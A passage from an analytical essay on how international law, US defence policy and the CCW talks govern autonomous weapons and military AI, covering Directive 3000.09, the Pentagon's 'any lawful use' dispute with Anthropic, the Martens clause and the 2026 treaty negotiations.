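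The most ambitious attempt to clarify the law is a manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare, which the Lieber Institute at West Point is preparing under the law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts. According to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, a report on an April 2026 meeting in Singapore, the drafters draw on the usual sources of international law, record a range of reasonable views where lawyers disagree, and have a "red team" attack their conclusions. They will also consult governments. The project began with autonomous weapons, now also covers decision-support systems, and is expected to continue into 2027.

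The drafters modelled the new manual on the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, and it will likewise not create law or bind anyone. But a military lawyer with an hour to advise a commander may well consult it first. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, told the workshop that the difficulty is interpreting and applying the law well, not finding it. A manual can help by, for instance, explaining what a reviewer should check before approving a target. It can't choose between two defensible readings on behalf of states. Where states disagree about mistaken self-defence, it could describe both strict liability and Deeks's standards of care, but a government would still pick the one that suited it.

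Governments can also make political declarations, which are not legally binding. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November, dropping a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. States that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, test systems throughout their lives, train users to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises cover all military AI, including software that recommends targets, but nobody checks whether states keep them. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

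The United States presented that declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague. The summits produce their own non-binding texts. About 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. A voluntary process depends on governments wanting to be seen taking part, and the two leading military AI powers no longer seemed to care about that.

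### The American directive

National policy can be much more specific than a summit text, because a government can order its own officers to follow it. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, longer than almost any other country. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), is under revision. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt.

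Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter service. Their review covers some systems and not others:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that hunts for any tank of a certain model | Yes | It selects its own targets from a general class |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has chosen | No | It counts as semi-autonomous |
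| Supervised ship's gun that shoots at missiles | No | The directive exempts defence against time-critical attacks |
| Supervised gun that selects and shoots at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Separate software that lists targets for an officer | No | It is not a weapon system |

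This policy is in places more precise than IHL. For example, it requires an under-secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which no international rule does, though it contains no numbers. But it does not define its central phrase, and "appropriate" judgement might mean approving each target or only deciding to launch the weapon.

The directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons, and it does not require a human operator to be in the loop. Officials have made it sound stricter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

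The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders cannot tell how often such waivers are granted. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not discuss the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

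On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on the *Washington Post*, found that the government had not published a new version by late September. Apparently it still had not done so by early December. According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats had pressed to remove several safeguards from the UN text, some of which resembled provisions in the directive.

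The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons without waiting for the revised rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a new command for drones and robots to begin initial operations by October 2027.

There is a case for a yearly review. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date within six months. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for an update that would treat the software linking sensors to weapons as itself a weapon system, which could bring programs like Maven under the directive. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is not very worried about the revision because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons.

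Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, is more worried. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidents that kill American troops or civilians in allied countries (Gallego, 2026). Allies might then close their bases to American forces, and an enemy that knew this could trick a hastily built weapon into causing such an accident. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to keep the safeguards, whatever international law requires.

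Congress could make the policy harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. These records would help an investigator establish a breach. However, the bill does not clearly define "appropriate" judgement, and the Pentagon office that would oversee testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

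The directive shows that an armed force can turn vague duties into procedures without a treaty. But the government that wrote those procedures can waive them, keep their results secret and order a rewrite in three months. Other states have no right to object unless the outcome also violates international law.

### Is "any lawful use" a sufficient limit?

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that companies supplying it with AI models must allow "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven system, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

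The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A company also knows little about the military situation in which its model will be used. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research, feared that forces would come to depend on a model and then find in an emergency that its maker had blocked it. The law would still apply to everything those forces did. If a model were too unreliable to tell soldiers from civilians, using it to select targets could be illegal under existing law.

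Anthropic argued that today's AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human oversight. A developer may know better than its customer how a model fails, and requiring that use be "lawful" would not necessarily exclude autonomous weapons, because IHL contains no general ban on them. If tests showed that a model chose the wrong target once in 200 attacks, whether a commander could lawfully use it would depend on the expected harm, the military advantage and the feasible alternatives. The Pentagon's own lawyers would make that assessment, usually in secret, and a court would rarely review it. A contract that prohibits the use altogether avoids relying on their assessment.

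"Lawful" is also a lower standard than the Pentagon's own policy sets. A weapon that has not passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09 might still be legal under IHL. A supplier that has agreed to allow any lawful use cannot rely on its contract to object if the Pentagon waives the review.

Trump's June order took the Pentagon's side. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the policy as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The policy protects forces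 from losing a vital tool in battle. It also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in use can warn the government but cannot switch the model off without approval.

Both sides have a point, but neither arrangement is a good substitute for public rules. A company's restriction disappears if its managers change their minds or the Pentagon buys from a competitor. "Any lawful use" is an adequate limit only where the law is clear and someone other than the user can check the facts, and usually neither condition holds for autonomous weapons. Horowitz suggests that Congress write the human role in decisions to use force into law. This would leave the choice to elected representatives, where the Pentagon says it belongs, and make that role harder for the Pentagon to abandon.

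### The Martens clause

When no treaty covers a case, lawyers sometimes turn to the Martens clause. Its modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants in such cases under the protection of principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to existing law. On a narrow reading, it is only a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover an issue. Others use it as a guide to interpretation: if a rule has two plausible meanings, a judge should prefer the more humane one. On the broadest reading, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are law in their own right, and could make a weapon illegal even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous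 weapons would violate both.

The ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons gives little support to the bold reading of the Martens clause. Britain told the Court that the clause does not make any weapon illegal by itself, and Russia argued that later treaties had made it redundant. The Court rejected Russia's argument and called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But it did not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances, although much of the world's public abhorred them.

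Public conscience is also hard to measure. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries around the end of 2020, 61% of respondents opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. But Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they read that other countries were developing such weapons. A court will hesitate to ban a weapon based on the dictates of public conscience if they depend on what respondents are told about other countries.

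The Martens Clause is more useful as a guide to interpretation. For example, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I does not specify whether recognition of a surrender should be judged by what a drone's software could detect or by what a person watching its video could. The principles of humanity favour the second reading, because it spares more people who have stopped fighting. Adopting that reading would not require a new rule, because the existing text allows it.

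Samuel White, a legal scholar at the Singapore workshop, suggested that the Martens Clause's principles of humanity and public conscience also remain relevant when someone secretly corrupts the data used to train a military system. That is harder to accept if the sabotage happens in peacetime, because the clause is part of the law of armed conflict. For the same reason, it can't settle whether an accidental strike violates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, or how certain a government must be before it acts in self-defence. Russia's argument that existing law already covers every AI weapon would limit the clause further, because it would leave few "cases not covered" in which to apply it.

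## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons change?

On 4 September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed by consensus on a set of "elements of an instrument", the closest thing yet to a draft treaty on autonomous weapons. The group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on them over three years. The elements are not legally binding, and the day before the agreement France had reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the group recommended only that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

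Many of the elements repeat existing law, but putting them in a treaty would still matter because some states have not joined the treaties that already contain them. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but all belong to the CCW. If they joined a new CCW treaty that repeated the duties to take precautions and review weapons, it would bind them to those duties without anyone having to prove that customary law already did. Other elements would require more of every state than IHL now does.

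### The December draft and the September text

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on an earlier draft in December 2025. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised that draft several times before September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 | Compared with IHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Bans their use | Ban still there on 3 September | Restates the ban on indiscriminate attacks |
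| Making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed | Mostly new |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Disputed |
| Permitted targets | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Limit gone by July | New |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" | Restates Article 36 for parties to the Protocol |
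| Testing | States should ensure that users understand a weapon's limits and effects | Its use and effects must be such that people can understand them | More specific |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people, never machines | Kept | Restates |

The adopted definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by its operator, as Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The chair recorded the group's understanding that the definition applies to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular tank formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon sent to look for any tank of a certain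 model is therefore autonomous under the definition.

Delegations disagreed about when human control over an attack should exclude a weapon from the definition. One version excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate objected that people have already made the critical judgement when they pick the target. But if an officer chose a tank formation at six in the morning and the weapon reached it at noon, the tanks might have parked beside a hospital in the meantime. The extra condition would have kept such attacks under the treaty's rules.

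The order of words in "control and human judgment" may matter too. In the December version, "human" could describe both judgement and control, but in the later one it describes only judgement. A state could now argue that a timer or a geographical limit supplies the control. The United States had earlier opposed combining the two terms into one standard, arguing that each state would interpret it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to spell out existing IHL duties and practical measures instead. Austria replied that the idea of control was not far from existing law and pointed to the precautions in Article 57(2). Panama said human control was the reason states had created the group.

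The practical measures would probably change more than either phrase. Under the December draft, states should limit the types of targets, area, duration and number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human. IHL does not list these limits, although a commander may need them to comply with it. In the hypothetical case of the weapon circling above a road, the commander had to switch it off after about six minutes to keep the chance of a civilian arriving below 5%. A treaty requiring a time limit would force commanders to do that calculation. However, the draft contained no figures, so a state could comply with a 24-hour limit.

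### What the group removed

The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September (UNODA, 2026). The revision dropped the paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons that states cannot use lawfully. The chair, In den Bosch, explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that future negotiations might return to the issue.

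Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines were among the states that regretted the deletion or worried about it. India and Armenia were concerned about diversion, in which weapons sold to one buyer end up with another. Without the paragraph, the elements do much less about a company that sells faulty drones to an army with no engineers to test them. The army would still be forbidden to use the drones unlawfully, but it might discover the fault only after they had killed civilians.

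The December draft does not require autonomous weapons to be predictable. The July draft required them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, meaning roughly that users can foresee what the weapon will do, trust it to work, reconstruct what it did and find out why. On 3 September, Chile complained that the revised draft no longer treated explainability as equal to the other three, according to a United Nations transcript. Peru welcomed the fact that the other three remained. Norway called the revised draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker.

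The text did become weaker. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*, says that American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of the requirement for predictable systems, a reference to ethical considerations, and human review of targets selected by AI during the final negotiations. This is consistent with Austria's statement to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

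The American delegation justified the changes it wanted by saying on 3 September that the text must state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. This is a fair demand, since no IHL treaty requires a weapon to be "explainable". But it does not justify removing the requirement, because the group could have kept it as a recommendation. The ICRC had also argued that predictability puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

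Predictability also protects civilians in a way that average accuracy does not. Suppose two weapons each choose the wrong target in 2% of test attacks. The first weapon's errors are random. The second weapon's errors all occur when the sun is low, which was true of a tenth of the tests, so its error rate in those conditions is 20%. A commander who knows only the average might launch the second weapon at sunset, but one who knows the pattern can avoid almost all of its errors by not using it around dawn and dusk.

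Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards treaty talks.

### The two rules the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC also considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations, but wanted any treaty to include two rules that go beyond IHL. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and missiles.

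The first proposal borrows its central phrase from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC fears that these autonomous weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police would start to use them. Human rights law generally allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that attacks anyone matching a profile would hardly meet that test. The ICRC also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire the weapons.

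A ban would mainly protect people on foot, because an autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank with its crew inside. Borderline cases would be hard to settle, such as a weapon that looks for motorcycles because enemy troops ride them into battle. Its target profile describes an object but is used in practice to find people.

Under a ban, a force could still attack with the same drones if a pilot chose each target. The ban could therefore push commanders back to artillery, as opponents can argue, only where the drones had no link to a person or there were too few people to watch them. The ban would also come at a bad time for governments that fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and may not want to give up another weapon against infantry.

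A civilian bus that sometimes carries soldiers shows the case for the second rule most clearly. Suppose an army uses the bus for two of the ten hours it is on the road each day. A weapon that recognises the bus perfectly, but finds it at a random time during those ten hours, has a four in five chance of striking it during civilian use. Better image recognition would not solve this problem, which does not arise with a tank.

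This limit also has drawbacks. Armed groups own few tanks and often fight from pickup trucks and ordinary houses, so an army fighting them could rarely use autonomous weapons. A more serious objection is that the limit could weaken defence against drones. A cheap camera drone that carries a grenade is arguably military by use, not by nature, since civilians can buy the same model for filming. A strict reading of the rule might therefore prohibit an automatic gun from shooting it down. States could fix this with a narrow exception for unmanned aircraft approaching a military position.

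The December draft had contained something similar, although it referred only to "military objects". The ICRC took that phrase to cover only objects that are military by nature, and objected when it was removed. Restoring that wording would probably be easier than banning weapons that target people, because states had already provisionally accepted it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to states to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". They called the Review Conference the clearest available path to a decision to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they had asked states to conclude one by 2026.

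Support had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil made the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 42 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128 parties. During the conference, it listed 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one.

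The conference began on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed during the week:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year.
- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
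- On Friday afternoon, states discussed negotiating a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

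Russia again relied on existing law, and its chief delegate reportedly said that his government had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but by his account only Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" in the last hours. Much of the bargaining was private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have accepted that word if Russia had. China had asked in September for a mandate acceptable to everyone and supported developing rules within the CCW, but did not commit to a treaty.

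Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Jurist reported that the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. He said the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

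The Swiss view has some basis, because the earlier mandate required the experts only to formulate elements, while the new one requires them to produce an instrument. The loss of the word "negotiate" may also matter less than the campaigners suggest. CCW states agreed in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, but the talks collapsed four years later without a protocol. As long as any of the 128 parties can block the result, a stronger verb gives supporters better arguments but doesn't help them overcome an objection. If each party had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28%.

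Consensus has sometimes produced a ban, as in 1995, when CCW states prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But no major power thought it needed those lasers to win a war, whereas several now think they need autonomous weapons.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go outside the CCW. One option is the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but it called on CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), so the vote does not show that 156 states would support talks in the General Assembly. Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to the subject, and Russia also opposes moving it elsewhere.

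The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty shows how the General Assembly can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Most of the states that had negotiated under the consensus rule still supported the treaty, and China joined in 2020. But a vote cannot make a government join. Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying.

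The other option is for willing states to negotiate a treaty among themselves. Norway and its partners did this when the CCW talks on cluster munitions were going badly, and they completed a treaty banning the weapons in 2008. More than 100 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

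Such a treaty could still affect states outside it. If Germany joined, its officers might be barred from helping to plan an American attack with banned drones, and banks might stop lending to companies that make them. Willing states could also adopt both of the ICRC's proposals, which would probably never pass in a process that requires consensus.

Violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to detect than violations of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that chooses its own targets may differ only in its software from one that needs a pilot to choose them. A state could switch thousands of drones to choosing their own targets within hours. A treaty could require weapons to record who or what chose each target, as a bill before the US Senate would for American weapons, but investigators would still need access to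 the records.

The General Assembly looks like the more promising of the two routes. It includes Iran and North Korea, which are not CCW parties. Negotiators could start from elements that Russia and the United States have already accepted as non-binding text. They could also begin while the expert group works, so that supporters would not lose two more years if the group failed to produce a binding protocol in 2028. If the group did produce one, the Assembly could support that instead.

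### Software that recommends targets

A treaty based on the elements would exclude many of the AI systems that armies use most. The definition covers systems that can engage a target without intervention by their operator. If Lavender flags a man and an officer approves a strike, the officer has intervened, even if he or she reviewed the target for only 20 seconds.

The definition may cover slightly more than this suggests. Because it depends on capability, it could include a program connected to a launcher if the crew can switch off the approval step, even while they leave it on. The word "combination" could also broaden it. The December draft required a weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! article that the new phrase, "operating together", may cover sensors and analysis software that only sometimes feed information to an autonomous weapon.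 States might then have to review those tools as parts of a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

Even on Sari's reading, the definition applies only if the network includes an autonomous weapon, so it does not apply when software proposes a building and an officer orders a missile strike on its coordinates. If the published accounts of Minab are right, the elements would not have required anyone to check whether the building was still part of a military base. The December draft's request that states reduce automation bias covered only autonomous weapons, but officers who approve long lists of recommendations may be at least as prone to it.

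States could extend the treaty by defining "intervention" to require that a person have the evidence for the particular target, enough time to examine it and the power to refuse. A system whose operator merely clicked "approve" would then have to meet the same rules as one with no operator. The United States and Russia would probably resist this, since it would cover software that armies already rely on. A shorter protocol on target recommendations might be easier to agree on. It could require, for example, that systems display the age of the information behind every proposed target.

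### Decisions to start a war

The elements barely address the law on resort to force. The December draft mentioned compliance with international law, "in particular IHL". When the chair presented the final text, he described its rule on control and human judgement as ensuring compliance with the law "applicable in armed conflict". The CCW also applies to armed conflicts. On the usual view, IHL covers even the first attack between two states, so a treaty could regulate how an autonomous missile selects its target in that attack, but it would not settle whether the state had any right to fire.

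The treaty would also not cover software that recommended a first strike, or a warning system that wrongly reported incoming missiles if it only advised a president. Neither the December draft nor the changes the chair described in September set a standard of care for mistaken self-defence or settled whether an accidental strike violates Article 2(4).

Some of the practical measures could still prevent accidents that start wars. Under the December draft, states should confine autonomous weapons to a defined area, be able to deactivate them in time and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. If the drone that strayed from state B into state C had shut down on leaving its permitted area, the nine people in C might have lived. But the drone had miscalculated its position, so the limit would have worked only if the drone had a second, independent way to determine where it was.

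The measures would do less to stop the two fleets of underwater vehicles from provoking each other, because each fleet could stay within its own limits and still respond to the other. Their governments would need a rule on how such systems should behave when they meet, which the December draft did not include.
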